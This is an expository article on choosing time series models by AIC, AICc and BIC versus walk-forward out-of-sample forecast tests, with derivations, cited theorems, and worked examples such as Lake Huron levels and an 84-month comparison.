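# Choosing Time Series Models by AIC and Testing Them on Out-of-Sample Forecasts

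## What AIC measures and how forecasts are tested on new data

The Akaike information criterion (AIC) is a number used to choose among models of the same data. It combines a measure of how closely a model fits with a penalty for each parameter estimated from the data, and the analyst chooses the model with the lowest value. The Japanese statistician Hirotugu Akaike introduced it in the early 1970s, and time series were among its first applications. A forecaster can also choose a model by holding back some of the data, forecasting it with each model, and comparing the errors. AIC uses only the data the model was fitted to, but it also estimates how well the model would predict data outside the sample. When the two methods disagree, the analyst has to decide which estimate to trust.

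### A series, its models and their forecasts

A time series is a set of observations in time order, usually at equal intervals. *Modeling and Analysis of Time Series Data* (Ionides, 2026), a set of university course notes, uses the level of Lake Huron each January from 1860 to 2014. The series has 155 values, with a mean of about 176.5 metres.

The simplest useful model for such a series is an autoregression, in which each value depends on the values just before it. An autoregressive model of order p, written AR(p), has the form

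y_t = c + φ₁y_{t−1} + … + φ_p y_{t−p} + ε_t

where c and the φ's are constants to estimate and the ε's are independent normal errors with mean zero and variance σ². An ARMA(p,q) model adds the last q errors to the right-hand side, each with its own coefficient. Petropoulos, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2022), in *Wielding Occam's razor*, compare the mechanism to multiple regression, with lagged values of the series and lagged forecast errors as the predictors.

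Ionides estimates the constants by maximum likelihood. The likelihood is the probability density that the model assigns to the observed series, viewed as a function of the parameters, and the maximum likelihood estimates are the parameter values that maximize it. Analysts nearly always work with the logarithm of the likelihood, ℓ. For a time series, ℓ is the sum, over all dates, of the log density of each observation given the earlier ones. In-sample fit therefore already measures how well the model predicts one step ahead, but the parameters used for every prediction are estimated from the whole sample, including the values being predicted.

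A genuine forecast has an origin, the last date whose data it may use, and a horizon, the number of periods from the origin to the date being forecast. From an origin of January 2014, the forecast for January 2016 has a horizon of 2. Under an AR(1), the forecast moves closer to the mean as the horizon grows. If φ₁ were 0.8 and the lake stood 0.5 metres above its mean, the model would forecast 0.40 metres above the mean for the next January and 0.32 for the one after.

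The usual score for a set of forecasts is the mean squared forecast error (MSFE). If ŷ_{t+h|t} is the forecast made at origin t for h periods ahead, and there are m such forecasts, then

MSFE = (1/m) Σ (y_{t+h} − ŷ_{t+h|t})²

Fit inside the sample is a poor substitute for this score. In *Model Selection Techniques*, Ding, Tarokh and Yang (2018) simulated series of 100 to 3,000 observations from an AR(3) process and fitted autoregressions of every order from 1 to 15. The average squared error inside the sample fell with each added lag at every sample size, but on new data from the same process it was lowest at order 3.

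The true order does not always forecast best. When Ding and colleagues raised the true order to 10, the true model still forecast best with 2,000 and 3,000 observations. With 100 or 500 observations, another order forecast better because the error from estimating so many coefficients outweighed the benefit of the extra lags. When they instead generated data from a moving average process, which no finite autoregression reproduces exactly, the best order kept growing with the sample size.

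### The formulas for AIC, AICc and BIC

Write k for the number of estimated parameters, n for the number of observations and ℓ for the maximised log-likelihood. Then

AIC = −2ℓ + 2k

Lower is better. With normal errors, ℓ depends on the data only through the residual sum of squares (RSS), the total of the squared in-sample errors. Up to a constant that is the same for every model of the same n observations,

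AIC = n ln(RSS/n) + 2k

An AR(p) model with a constant has p + 2 parameters: the p autoregressive coefficients, the constant and the error variance. Leaving the variance out of every model's count would shift all the AIC values by 2 without changing the models' ranking.

The charge of 2 per parameter is a large-sample result, and it is too small when k is a sizeable fraction of n. The corrected criterion, AICc, adds a term that vanishes as n grows. Soch (2022), in *Corrected Akaike information criterion*, gives it in its standard form:

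AICc = AIC + (2k² + 2k)/(n − k − 1)

In a short series, the correction can change which model is selected. DelSole and Tippett (2021), in *Correcting the corrected AIC*, simulated 10,000 series of 23 observations from an AR(2) and used each criterion to select an order from 0 to 19. AIC selected the true order in 24% of the series and the maximum of 19 lags in 43%. AICc selected the true order in 88%. With 19 lags, the model has 21 parameters, so the denominator n − k − 1 is 1 and the correction adds 924 to AIC.

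The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) has the same shape with a different price:

BIC = −2ℓ + k ln n

BIC answers a different question from AIC. In *Estimating the Dimension of a Model*, Schwarz (1978) asked which model is most probable given the data. He showed that in large samples, under broad conditions, it is the model with the largest log-likelihood minus ½k ln n, whatever the prior probabilities. Multiplying this quantity by −2 gives the modern form of BIC. BIC penalizes each parameter by ln n and AIC by 2, so BIC's penalty is larger from eight observations on, and the difference grows with n.

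The three criteria do not all select the same model for Lake Huron. The AIC values below are from Ionides, and the other two columns are calculated from them using the formulas above.

| Model | k | AIC | AICc | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant mean only | 2 | 166.78 | 166.86 | 172.87 |
| AR(1) | 3 | −37.25 | −37.09 | −28.12 |
| AR(2) | 4 | −36.52 | −36.25 | −24.35 |
| ARMA(1,1) | 4 | −36.62 | −36.35 | −24.45 |
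| ARMA(2,1) | 5 | −37.41 | −37.01 | −22.20 |

Adding one lag lowers AIC by 204, so last January's level is a useful guide to this January's. After that, the differences in AIC are tiny. The ARMA(2,1) has the lowest AIC, 0.16 below the AR(1), but the AR(1) has the lower AICc by 0.08 and the lower BIC by almost 6.

Ionides also distrusts the ARMA(2,1) because of a simulation. He generated 1,000 series from the fitted AR(1) and fitted an ARMA(2,1) to each. The second autoregressive coefficient was often close to the one estimated from the lake data, even though its true value in the simulations was zero. He recommends AIC for finding a model with reasonable predictive skill, but cautions against treating a low AIC as proof that a model explains the data better.

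His full table also shows that the optimiser stopped short of the maximum likelihood for ARMA(3,2). An extra parameter can never lower the maximised likelihood, so it can raise AIC by 2 at most. But the reported AIC rises by 4.17, from −35.88 for ARMA(3,1) to −31.71 for ARMA(3,2).

### Why each parameter costs 2

The penalty looks arbitrary until one works through the simplest case, which Hansen (2010), in *A Winner's Curse for Econometric Models*, uses as his opening example. Take n independent observations x₁, …, x_n from a normal distribution with unknown mean μ and a variance known to be 1. The maximum likelihood estimate of μ is the sample average x̄. Measure the fit of any proposed mean m by

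Q(m) = −Σ(x_i − m)²

which is twice the log-likelihood apart from a constant.

Inside the sample, x̄ always fits at least as well as the true mean, since it is the value that maximises Q. Expanding the squares gives the size of its advantage:

Q(x̄) − Q(μ) = n(x̄ − μ)²

The variance of x̄ is 1/n, so the right-hand side averages exactly 1. This is the overfit, the part of the in-sample fit that comes from matching noise.

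Now draw n new observations y₁, …, y_n from the same distribution and score the old estimate x̄ on them, again relative to μ. The difference in fit is

−n(x̄ − μ)² + 2(x̄ − μ)Σ(y_i − μ)

The first term averages −1, and the second averages zero because the new observations are independent of the old ones. The estimate therefore scores 1 lower than the true mean on new data, on average, after scoring 1 higher on the old data. The average gap between the estimate's scores on the old and new data is 2.

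Suppose n is 25, the true mean is 10, the variance is 1 and the sample average is 10.3. In the sample, the sum of squared errors around the sample average is 25 × 0.3² = 2.25 lower than around the true mean. On a fresh sample of 25, it is expected to be 2.25 higher. This difference varies from one original sample to another and averages 1.

In a large sample, each of a model's k parameters adds the same amount to the gap between its fit in-sample and on new data. On average, 2ℓ is k higher at the fitted parameters than at the true ones in-sample, and k lower on a new sample of the same size. The fitted model's 2ℓ is therefore 2k higher in-sample than on new data, on average, and adding 2k to −2ℓ corrects for this. *AIC and Cross Entropy*, a textbook appendix, makes the same argument for ARMA models.

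The correction is right on average but can be far off in any one sample. From the joint distribution that Hansen derives, the standard deviation of the gap is √(12k), or about 3.5 for a single parameter whose average gap is 2. Kitagawa (2025), in *Information Criterion for the Gaussian and/or Laplace Distribution Models*, isolates another source of noise by splitting the bias of the log-likelihood into three parts. Two of them are the overfit and the shortfall, worth k/2 each on the log-likelihood scale. The third arises because some samples are easier to fit than others, even with the true parameters. It averages zero, but its variance grows in proportion to n. This part is identical for any two models that both contain the true process, so it cancels in the difference between their AICs, which is informative even though a single AIC value means little by itself.

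### What the derivation assumes

The penalty of 2 per parameter relies on a correctly specified likelihood, meaning that the model reproduces the true process for some parameter values. Lin's *Asymptotic Theory and AIC* gives the general case, in which the expected gap on the log-likelihood scale is the trace of J⁻¹K. Here J is the average curvature of the log-likelihood and K is the variance of its slope, both per observation. When the model is correct, J equals K and the trace is k, the number of parameters.

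AIC's parameter count can be far from the correct deduction when the model does not match the data. Kitagawa fitted a normal distribution, which has two parameters, to data from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails. AIC deducts 2 from the log-likelihood, but the correct deduction is about 3.5. More data does not remove the error, since the correct deduction is 3.87 with 25 observations and still 3.50 with 1,600. For a normal model, it equals half of one plus the kurtosis, a measure of tail weight that is 3 for normal data and 6 for Laplace data. Estimating kurtosis from the sample could in principle correct the penalty, but Kitagawa found such estimates too unstable to rely on in short samples.

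The new data must also come from the same process as the old. In the derivation, they are a second sample of the same size, independent of the first. For a time series, that means an independent rerun of history, which is how Ding and colleagues define the loss on new data in their simulation. A forecaster has the slightly different task of predicting how the one history that happened will continue. DelSole and Tippett point out that the exact derivation of AICc also assumes the predictors have the same values in both samples, which cannot literally be true when the predictors are past values of the series itself. They add that nobody knows the exact small-sample criterion for autoregressions. AICc nevertheless did well in their AR(2) experiment.

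The averages of +k and −k apply to a model that the analyst chose before looking at the data. Picking the lowest AIC from a long list tends to favour models that happen to overfit a lot, and the formula does not correct for this search.

### A worked comparison

Suppose a forecaster has 100 observations and a small autoregression with an RSS of 100. Adding two lags brings the RSS down to 95. The fit term changes by 100 ln(0.95) = −5.1 and the AIC penalty rises by 4, so

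change in AIC = −5.13 + 4 = −1.1

and AIC favours the larger model. Under BIC the two lags cost 2 ln(100) = 9.2:

change in BIC = −5.13 + 9.21 = +4.1

and the smaller model wins. To justify two more lags at this sample size, the RSS has to fall below 96.1 by AIC's standard and below 91.2 by BIC's. The verdict of AICc depends on where the forecaster started. If the smaller model has 3 parameters, AICc falls by 0.7 and agrees with AIC. If it already has 11, AICc rises by 0.1 and the extra lags stay out.

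Useless lags also reduce the RSS a little. Under Wilks's large-sample approximation, adding two lags with true coefficients of zero lowers −2ℓ by 2 on average. In a single comparison, AIC selects these lags about 13.5% of the time, when the reduction exceeds its penalty of 4. BIC has a penalty of 9.2 and selects them about 1% of the time. But AIC is also more likely than BIC to include lags with small but real effects.

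Dividing the AIC difference by n gives approximately the proportional change in one-step MSFE that AIC predicts for new data. Here that is −1.13/100, a reduction of about 1.1%. The average squared error fell by 5% within the sample, so by this estimate most of that gain came from overfitting.

### Scoring forecasts on data outside the sample

The more direct estimate comes from forecasting data that were not used to fit the model. The simplest method is to split the series once, fit the model to the first part and score its forecasts on the second. Svetunkov (2025), in *Rolling Origin*, explains that an outlier or a shift in level near a single split can make a poor model look better than a more suitable one. Walk-forward evaluation repeats the test from several past origins, each time using only earlier data, and averages the scores. *Yield Curve Forecasting using Machine Learning and Econometrics*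 (2026) describes its two usual versions, an expanding window that keeps all the earlier data and a sliding (or rolling) window of fixed length. The forecaster must exclude later data when preparing the series as well as when fitting the model. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (2022) includes smoothing, decomposition and normalisation among the steps that can leak future values into a forecast.

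The walk-forward MSFE does not require any candidate model to be correctly specified, and forecasters can compute it at whichever horizon they need. AIC instead scores the whole predicted distribution one step ahead. But like AIC, the MSFE is an estimate, and it is based on a limited number of past errors. Its relevance to the next forecast depends on the process staying much the same.

A structural break is a lasting change in the parameters of that process. *Structural Breaks in Time Series* (2018) represents a series with m breaks as a regression with m + 1 regimes, in which some or all of the coefficients change at each break date. Such a change is hard to recognise at the time. For years, people worried that dredging, water diversion or climate change was permanently lowering Lake Huron, and then the level surged. A forecaster at an origin of January 2014 had 155 observations for judging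 whether the low levels were a break or another slow swing of a stable autoregression.

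## The case for choosing a model by AIC

The case for AIC is strongest when the process that generates the data doesn't change. Old observations are then as informative as recent ones, so a method that uses all of them to estimate and compare the models should have an advantage over one that sets some aside. Defenders of AIC also cite a proof that, in large samples, the model AIC selects forecasts about as well as the best candidate. They cite results on how much information out-of-sample comparisons waste too, although some of those results support BIC more than AIC.

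### Shibata's efficiency theorem

The central theorem comes from Ritei Shibata's *Asymptotically Efficient Selection of the Order of the Model for Estimating Parameters* (1980), which assumes that the series follows a stationary autoregression with infinitely many lags and independent normal errors, so every model the forecaster can fit is an approximation. The candidates are autoregressions of order 1 to K, where K grows with the sample size n but more slowly than √n.

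No model can bring the one-step MSFE below σ², the variance of the errors. Ing and Wei (2005), in *Order Selection for Same-Realization Predictions in Autoregressive Processes*, write the excess over σ² at order k as approximately

L(k) = kσ²/N + B(k)

where N = n − K. The first term is the variance that comes from estimating k coefficients, and it rises by σ²/N with each lag. The second term is the squared bias, which is the error from leaving out all the lags beyond k. It falls as k increases but never reaches zero, so the best order, k*, keeps growing with the sample.

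Shibata found a lower limit on the error that any data-based choice of order can achieve in large samples, and he proved that a close relative of AIC attains this limit. AIC also attains it, meaning that the excess MSFE of the model AIC selects, divided by L(k*), converges to 1. Statisticians call this property asymptotic efficiency.

The penalty of 2 produces this result because AIC tracks L(k). At order k, the average squared error inside the sample is about (σ² + B(k))(1 − k/n), since overfitting lowers it by a fraction k/n. Taking the logarithm and adding AIC's penalty of 2k/n gives approximately

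ln σ² + B(k)/σ² + k/n

Apart from the small difference between n and N, this is a constant plus L(k)/σ². The order with the lowest AIC is therefore close to the order that best balances bias and variance.

In any one sample, AIC also contains noise. Shibata (1989), in *Statistical Aspects of Model Selection*, explains why this noise does not invalidate the result. The overfit of an order-k model has an approximate chi-squared distribution with mean k and standard deviation √(2k). The standard deviation equals the mean at 2 lags but is only a tenth of it at 200. The best order grows without limit as the sample grows, so the noise becomes negligible relative to the quantity that AIC estimates. If the true order were 3, the best order would stop growing and this argument would fail.

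BIC's penalty is ln n per lag, so it approximately minimises (ln n − 1)kσ²/N + B(k) and selects too few lags. Hsu, Ing and Tong, in *On Model Selection from a Finite Family of Possibly Misspecified Time Series*, list BIC as not efficient in this setting. As a rough example, suppose that σ² is 1, B(k) is 1/k² and both n and N are about 1,000. The best order is 13, with an excess of 0.0189. The expression for BIC is smallest at order 7, where the excess is 0.0274, or 45% higher. With a million observations, the best order is 126, but the expression for BIC is smallest at order 54, where the excess is 2.1 times the minimum.

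A forecaster would see a smaller difference than these ratios suggest. With 1,000 observations, the total MSFE is 1.019 at the best order and 1.027 at BIC's, a gap of 0.8%. Whether a penalty of exactly 2 per lag beats other fixed penalties also depends on the process. Ing and Wei show that 2 is strictly the best when the bias falls as a power of k, as it does in this example. When the bias falls exponentially, as it does for any ARMA process with a moving average part, every fixed penalty above 1 per lag does equally well in the limit.

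### From the theorem to an actual forecast

Shibata's theorem concerns forecasts of an independent copy of the series. Ing and Wei gave the first proof that AIC is also efficient for forecasting the next value of the observed series. Their proof needs the extra condition that L(k) rises fast enough on either side of its minimum, which ordinary ARMA processes satisfy.

Results do not automatically carry over between forecasts of the series used to fit the model and forecasts of an independent copy. For a random walk with a correctly specified model, estimation error adds only about 15% as much to the MSFE for the original series as for an independent copy. Bhansali, in *Asymptotically Efficient Autoregressive Model*, extended the efficiency result to forecasts several steps ahead, using a separate autoregression for each horizon.

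Ing and Wei also tested AIC in samples of realistic size. They simulated 24 ARMA(1,1) processes 20,000 times each and compared the excess MSFE of the order AIC selected with that of each process's best single order. AIC's excess was 1.23 to 3.48 times that of the best order with 60 observations, and 1.26 to 1.99 times with 1,000. The highest ratios came from processes whose autoregressive and moving average parts nearly cancelled, leaving little to predict.

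So the ratio approaches its limit of 1 slowly, and for many of the processes it barely changed. But the best order's excess at 1,000 observations was only 8% to 24% of its value at 60, so a ratio of 1.5 meant a much smaller excess in the longer series.

### Stone's equivalence with cross-validation

Under some conditions, AIC gives the same answer as leave-one-out cross-validation, even though it doesn't hold back any observations. Leave-one-out cross-validation removes one observation, fits the model to the rest, scores its prediction of the missing value, and repeats this for every observation. Stone (1977), in *An Asymptotic Equivalence of Choice of Model by Cross-Validation and Akaike's Criterion*, scored each prediction by the log density that the model assigned to the missing value. In large samples, the total of these scores is approximately ℓ − k, which is AIC divided by −2.

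The example of a normal mean with known variance 1 makes the equivalence easy to check. If the average of the other observations serves as the prediction of x_i, the error is n/(n − 1) times the ordinary residual. The leave-one-out sum of squares is therefore

RSS × (n/(n − 1))²

With 25 observations and an RSS of 24, this comes to 26.04. Apart from a constant, AIC is 24 + 2 = 26.

Stone's proof needs a random sample, maximum likelihood estimates, the logarithmic score and a model that is true for some parameter values. If the model is misspecified, the correction is no longer k. Shibata's 1989 review shows that, for independent observations, cross-validation then matches Kei Takeuchi's criterion, TIC, which replaces the parameter count with an estimate of the trace that Lin gives for the general case. Cross-validation therefore adjusts to a misspecified likelihood, unlike AIC. AIC's advantage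 here is computational, since it usually takes n times as many maximisations of the likelihood to cross-validate a model as to compute its AIC, which needs only one.

Lusompa (2025), in *Regression Model Selection Under General Conditions*, notes that leave-one-out cross-validation can overfit or underfit when observations depend on their neighbours, as they often do in a time series. One remedy is to leave out a block of observations on either side of the held-out one. Stone's theorem relates AIC to leave-one-out cross-validation, not to walk-forward evaluation. With 100 observations, leave-one-out fits every model to 99 of them, including any that come after the one left out, whereas a walk-forward test might begin with the first 50 and fits models only to observations that precede the forecast.

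### Out-of-sample tests as differences of Wald statistics

A more direct argument against walk-forward tests concerns what they measure. Hansen and Timmermann (2015), in *Equivalence Between Out-of-Sample Forecast Comparisons and Wald Statistics*, studied regressions estimated on an expanding window. The simplest case compares two nested models, the larger of which has q extra predictors. The first fraction ρ of the sample is used only for estimation, and the models forecast the rest. Let T be the smaller model's total squared forecast error minus the larger model's, with the difference divided by the error variance. The larger model wins if T is positive.

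A Wald statistic, W, measures how far a set of estimated coefficients is from zero relative to their sampling error. For a single coefficient, it is the square of the usual t-statistic. Hansen and Timmermann proved that, for one-step forecasts with constant error variance,

T ≈ W(all data) − W(initial sample) + q ln ρ

and the approximation error vanishes as the sample grows. The walk-forward comparison therefore starts from the ordinary full-sample evidence for the extra predictors and subtracts the evidence already present in the initial sample.

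Suppose there are 200 observations, the first 100 provide the initial estimates, and the larger model adds two lags. If W is 9 on the full sample and 5 on the first half, T is about 9 − 5 − 1.4 = 2.6 and the larger model wins. If W on the first half is 8 instead, T is about −0.4 and the smaller model wins, even though W on the full sample is still 9. AIC would include the lags in both cases because the fall in −2ℓ is close to the full-sample W in large samples, and 9 exceeds the penalty of 4.

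The approximation works well at moderate sample sizes. In simulations with 200 observations, six processes and ten splits, the correlation between its two sides ranged from 0.926 to 0.980. A version of the theorem covers any two linear regressions, nested or not.

The subtraction reduces the test's power to detect predictors that matter. Hansen and Timmermann calculate that starting the forecasts after three quarters of the sample instead of one quarter loses as much power as discarding 42% of the data. But their argument applies to the hypothesis that the models would forecast equally well with their limiting parameter values. A forecaster must use estimated parameters, and a predictor with a small real effect can make forecasts worse if its coefficient is hard to estimate. Hansen and Timmermann accept that out-of-sample evaluation gives information about this estimation error that a conventional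 full-sample test does not.

### Consistent selection and the penalties that achieve it

Forecasters often cite another theorem in favour of AIC. In *On the Selection of Forecasting Models* (2003, journal version 2006), Kilian and Inoue compared information criteria with selection by simulated out-of-sample MSFE, allowing every candidate to be misspecified. For stationary data, they showed that under suitable conditions an information criterion is consistent, meaning that its probability of selecting the best approximating model tends to 1. Under standard assumptions, the out-of-sample method keeps selecting over-large models with positive probability, which raises its forecast errors in finite samples. Both methods can choose the wrong model when the data have structural breaks that the models ignore.

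The "suitable conditions" exclude AIC in the cases where the penalty matters most. If one model is strictly better than all the others, its advantage in fit grows in proportion to n and eventually outweighs any modest penalty. The choice is harder when a larger model contains the best one plus some useless lags, because those lags still improve the fit by a random amount that does not shrink as n grows. To exclude them with a probability that tends to 1, the penalty per parameter must grow without limit, though more slowly than n. BIC's penalty of ln n and the Hannan–Quinn penalty of c ln ln n, with c above 2, both meet this requirement, but AIC's constant penalty of 2 does not.

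The table gives each method's approximate probability of adding two useless lags in a single comparison. The AIC, AICc and BIC values use Wilks's approximation, and the AICc row assumes that the smaller model has 3 parameters. The walk-forward values come from the limiting distribution that Hansen and Timmermann derived for an expanding window. For two extra lags, this distribution gives a probability of ½ρ^(1/√(1−ρ)).

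| Method | 100 observations | 1,000 observations |
|---|---|---|
| AIC | 13.5% | 13.5% |
| AICc | 11.1% | 13.3% |
| BIC | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| Walk-forward, initial sample one quarter | 10.1% | 10.1% |
| Walk-forward, initial sample one half | 18.8% | 18.8% |
| Walk-forward, initial sample three quarters | 28.1% | 28.1% |

Kilian and Inoue found that out-of-sample selection can add useless lags even in very large samples. AIC has the same flaw, and it adds useless lags more often than a walk-forward test that starts early enough. Kilian and Inoue's theorem is therefore an argument for BIC and similar criteria.

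A defender of AIC therefore cannot cite Shibata's theorem and Kilian and Inoue's as proof of the same point. Shibata's theorem supports a constant penalty of 2, but it requires that no candidate match the true process and that the list of candidates grow with the sample. Consistency requires a penalty that grows with the sample, and it matters most when the list is fixed and a small model is as good as any larger one. If the list is fixed and every model on it is wrong, AIC is no longer guaranteed to be efficient.

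Hsu and colleagues describe a compromise for forecasters who do not know whether one of their candidate models is true. The forecaster applies BIC twice, first to part of the data and then to all of it. If both selections agree, the forecaster keeps that model, and if they differ, the forecaster uses AIC. With a suitable partial sample, the procedure is consistent when a candidate is true and efficient when none is.

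### Diebold's argument against holding data back

In *Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later* (Diebold, 2012), the econometrician Francis Diebold objected to the widespread use of the Diebold–Mariano test, which he co-developed, for choosing between models. The test is a standard way to check whether one set of forecasts is significantly more accurate than another. It was meant for forecasts whose origin may be unknown, such as survey answers or market prices. Diebold argued that when analysts have the models themselves, better methods exist, and they all use the full sample.

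Diebold's first example is the choice between two nested linear regressions with normal errors, where the larger model is true. The most powerful test is the ordinary F-test, which compares the two models' full-sample residuals. In large samples, likelihood-ratio, Lagrange multiplier and Wald tests, which also use all the data, achieve the greatest possible power against small departures from the smaller model. A Bayesian analyst compares the probability of the whole observed series under each model. Diebold concludes that discarding data in a finite sample necessarily weakens the comparison.

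AIC fits this pattern. For a linear regression with normal errors, ranking models by AIC is the same as ranking them by

(RSS/n) × e^(2k/n)

With 100 observations and 5 parameters, AIC's penalty factor raises the in-sample average squared error by 10.5%. Diebold regards this as the right way to estimate out-of-sample error, because the analyst measures the fit on all the data and then corrects it for overfitting.

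Diebold does grant walk-forward selection one theoretical success, Ching-Zong Wei's 1992 proof that choosing the model with the smallest accumulated one-step errors is consistent. This seems to contradict Kilian and Inoue. A possible explanation, based on the formula behind the table, is that the probability of adding useless lags falls towards zero as the initial sample becomes a smaller share of the data. Diebold replies that BIC is also consistent, is easier to compute and should do better in finite samples. He adds that choosing where to split the sample gives the analyst one more setting to adjust until a favoured model wins.

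Diebold finds efficiency more compelling than consistency because the true process is surely never among the candidates, and this preference favours AIC over BIC. His examples of optimal tests support AIC less, since they show how best to detect a nonzero coefficient. Under the formula for L(k), a lag with a nonzero coefficient should still be left out if including it lowers the squared bias by less than σ²/N.

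More recent theory also weakens any claim that only full-sample criteria are optimal. Earlier proofs for AIC and BIC mostly required independent data or independent, identically distributed errors. Lusompa proves, under much broader conditions, that the loss of the selected model divided by the smallest loss among the candidates converges to 1 for cross-validation and pseudo out-of-sample forecasting as well as for information criteria. If all these methods reach the same limit, the argument for AIC has to rest on how well it uses the data in finite samples.

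### Short series, many series and AICc

One practical reason to use AIC is that it makes fuller use of a short series. A shop with three years of monthly sales has 36 observations. If a walk-forward test uses the first two years for its initial estimates, only 12 one-step errors remain for comparing the models. The models in that test are also fitted to only 24 to 35 observations, so it may favour a smaller model than the full 36 would support. AIC uses all 36 observations for both estimation and comparison.

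AIC takes less computation than a walk-forward test, which matters when there are many series. Choosing among 20 models for each of 10,000 products takes 200,000 fits with AIC. A walk-forward test that refits every model at 12 origins takes 2.4 million, plus a final fit of the selected model for each product.

Popular forecasting software chooses models this way. In the R package *forecast*, the function auto.arima chooses an ARIMA model, which is an ARMA model fitted to the changes in a series whose level is not stable. By default, it uses a statistical test to decide how many times to difference the series, then searches for the lag orders with the lowest AICc. The function ets chooses among exponential smoothing models, which give older observations less weight. It fits versions with different kinds of error, trend and seasonality, and keeps the one with the lowest AICc.

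The most common objection to AIC is that it overfits short series, which is why both functions use AICc. In DelSole and Tippett's simulation, AIC did overfit, but AICc largely solved the problem. A forecaster with a short series has little reason to use uncorrected AIC, and in a long series AIC and AICc are almost identical.

Because of that convergence, AICc behaves like AIC in large samples. In the table, its chance of adding two useless lags rises from 11.1% to 13.3% as the series grows from 100 observations to 1,000. AICc also assumes that the likelihood is correctly specified, so it does not remove the error that Kitagawa found when he fitted a normal model to Laplace data.

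A small-sample correction does not solve another problem with automatic ARIMA searches. If a model has one autoregressive term and one moving average term too many, the two can cancel, and the data cannot determine their coefficients. Shibata's review cites a proof by the statistician Edward Hannan that when an ARMA(1,1) is fitted to pure noise, the estimates of both coefficients converge to 1 or −1 instead of staying near zero. The usual chi-squared calculation of overfit then no longer applies, but AICc still penalizes the two terms as if it did.

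## The case for choosing a model by its walk-forward record

A walk-forward test does not rely on a formula for overfitting. If two redundant ARMA terms make a model's estimates unstable, the instability affects its forecast errors, however many parameters it has. The forecaster can also choose how much weight to give each kind of error.

### The procedure

Before starting, the forecaster fixes the candidates, the horizon h and the loss, which is the rule that turns an error into a score. With squared error as the loss, the steps are:

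1. Choose the first origin, R, late enough to leave the data needed to estimate the largest candidate.
2. Prepare the data using only observations up to the origin. This includes any choice of transformation, differencing or lag order.
3. Estimate every candidate on the prepared data.
4. Forecast the value h periods after the origin.
5. Subtract the forecast from the actual value and square the result.
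6. Move the origin forward, usually by one period, and repeat steps 2 to 5 until the origin is n − h.
7. Average each candidate's squared errors to get its MSFE, choose the lowest, and re-estimate that model on all n observations.

Moving the origin one period at a time gives n − R − h + 1 forecasts. Hyndman's *tsCV {forecast}* describes an R function that automates the loop and returns the errors by origin and horizon. The first few errors may be missing because the early samples are too short to fit the model. A large model can have more missing errors than a small one, so a fair comparison uses only the origins where every candidate has an error.

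Step 2 is the easiest to get wrong. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists*, a guide by Hansika Hewamalage, Klaus Ackermann and Christoph Bergmeir, gives the example of a one-day-ahead model that uses summary statistics for the whole current day. Nobody can run it before midnight, so people who work nine to five don't see the forecast until the day it predicts. Leaks can also come from other series. If a model learns from many series that cover different dates, the training data for one may include a shock, such as COVID-19, that is still in the future for another. Publication delays cause similar problems. *Yield Curve Forecasting using Machine Learning and Econometrics* mentions that earlier bond research has been criticized for using economic figures before their release. April's figures, for example, might not appear for another two months.

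Tashman (2000), whose review of out-of-sample testing became a standard reference, advised repeating the forecast from many origins to get enough forecasts at each horizon and a score that does not depend on one phase of the business cycle. A single origin provides only one forecast per horizon. Averaging the errors from that origin over a long test period does not solve this, because it mixes one-step forecasts with forecasts hundreds of steps ahead, which may depend on different features of the series.

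### An example with 84 months

Suppose a forecaster has 84 monthly observations and two models. Model A has 6 parameters and a −2ℓ of 230. Model B has 3 parameters and a −2ℓ of 239. Then

AIC of A = 230 + 2 × 6 = 242

AIC of B = 239 + 2 × 3 = 245

and A wins by 3 points. Dividing the difference by 84 gives a predicted one-step MSFE about 3.6% lower for A.

For the walk-forward test, the forecaster fits both models to months 1 to 60 and forecasts month 61. The next forecasts use months 1 to 61, and the last use months 1 to 83 to predict month 84. This gives 24 one-step forecasts from each model.

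| Month forecast | Actual | Forecast A | Squared error A | Forecast B | Squared error B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 61 | 103.0 | 101.5 | 2.25 | 102.0 | 1.00 |
| 62 | 101.2 | 100.7 | 0.25 | 100.2 | 1.00 |
| 70 | 98.0 | 101.0 | 9.00 | 99.5 | 2.25 |
| 84 | 106.4 | 105.2 | 1.44 | 105.6 | 0.64 |
| The other 20 months | | | 23.06 | | 25.11 |
| Total | | | 36.00 | | 30.00 |

The MSFE is 36/24 = 1.50 for A and 30/24 = 1.25 for B. Model A has the lower AIC, but its MSFE is 20% higher than B's.

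Part of the gap arises because the walk-forward models have less data than the final model will have, which hurts A more because it has three extra parameters. This effect is small. The walk-forward models are fitted to an average of about 72 months, so these parameters add roughly 3/72 of the error variance to the MSFE, compared with 3/84 for the full sample, a difference of 0.6% of the error variance.

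Month 70 matters much more. A missed by 3.0 and B by 1.5, and without that month the MSFE would be 1.17 for A and 1.21 for B. Before dropping A, the forecaster should find out what happened. The record is a good reason to use B if A forecast poorly because of an event that could recur, but not if someone entered the wrong figure for month 70.

The same 84 months provide fewer forecasts at longer horizons. With the first origin still at month 60, forecasting 12 months ahead would give only 13 errors for each model.

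### Windows and re-estimation

The example uses an expanding window. A rolling window of 60 months would use months 1 to 60 for the first forecast, months 2 to 61 for the second and months 24 to 83 for the last. Hewamalage and colleagues recommend an expanding window for short series. They note that the choice makes little difference to exponential smoothing, which already gives old observations little weight. A forecaster can also start with an expanding window and switch to a rolling one once the window reaches a chosen length.

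The best window depends on the model as well as the data. *Yield Curve Forecasting using Machine Learning and Econometrics* compares the two windows on daily US Treasury yields from 1977 to January 2024. For ARIMA, the average percentage errors differed by less than 0.1 points at every maturity. For LightGBM, a machine-learning method that combines many decision trees, the expanding window lowered the average errors by about 0.3 to 1.8 points.

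Older data can also make forecasts less accurate. Zou, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning and ARIMA Model Averaging for Adaptive Public Health Forecasting*, studied 190 weekly counts of COVID-19 cases in Ontario. ARIMA and XGBoost, another tree-based method, both had lower errors when they used only data from March 2022 onwards than when they used data from the whole pandemic. This comparison covers a single two-week forecast, so it is weak evidence for any particular window length. Trying many lengths and reporting the best is not a safe way to choose one either, because Rossi and Inoue (2012), in *Out-of-Sample Forecast Tests Robust to the Choice of Window Size*, identify this as a form of data snooping.

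The forecaster must also decide how often to re-estimate the coefficients. Tashman recommends recalibrating, which means estimating the coefficients again with the new observations, over updating, which means feeding the new observations into a model with fixed coefficients.

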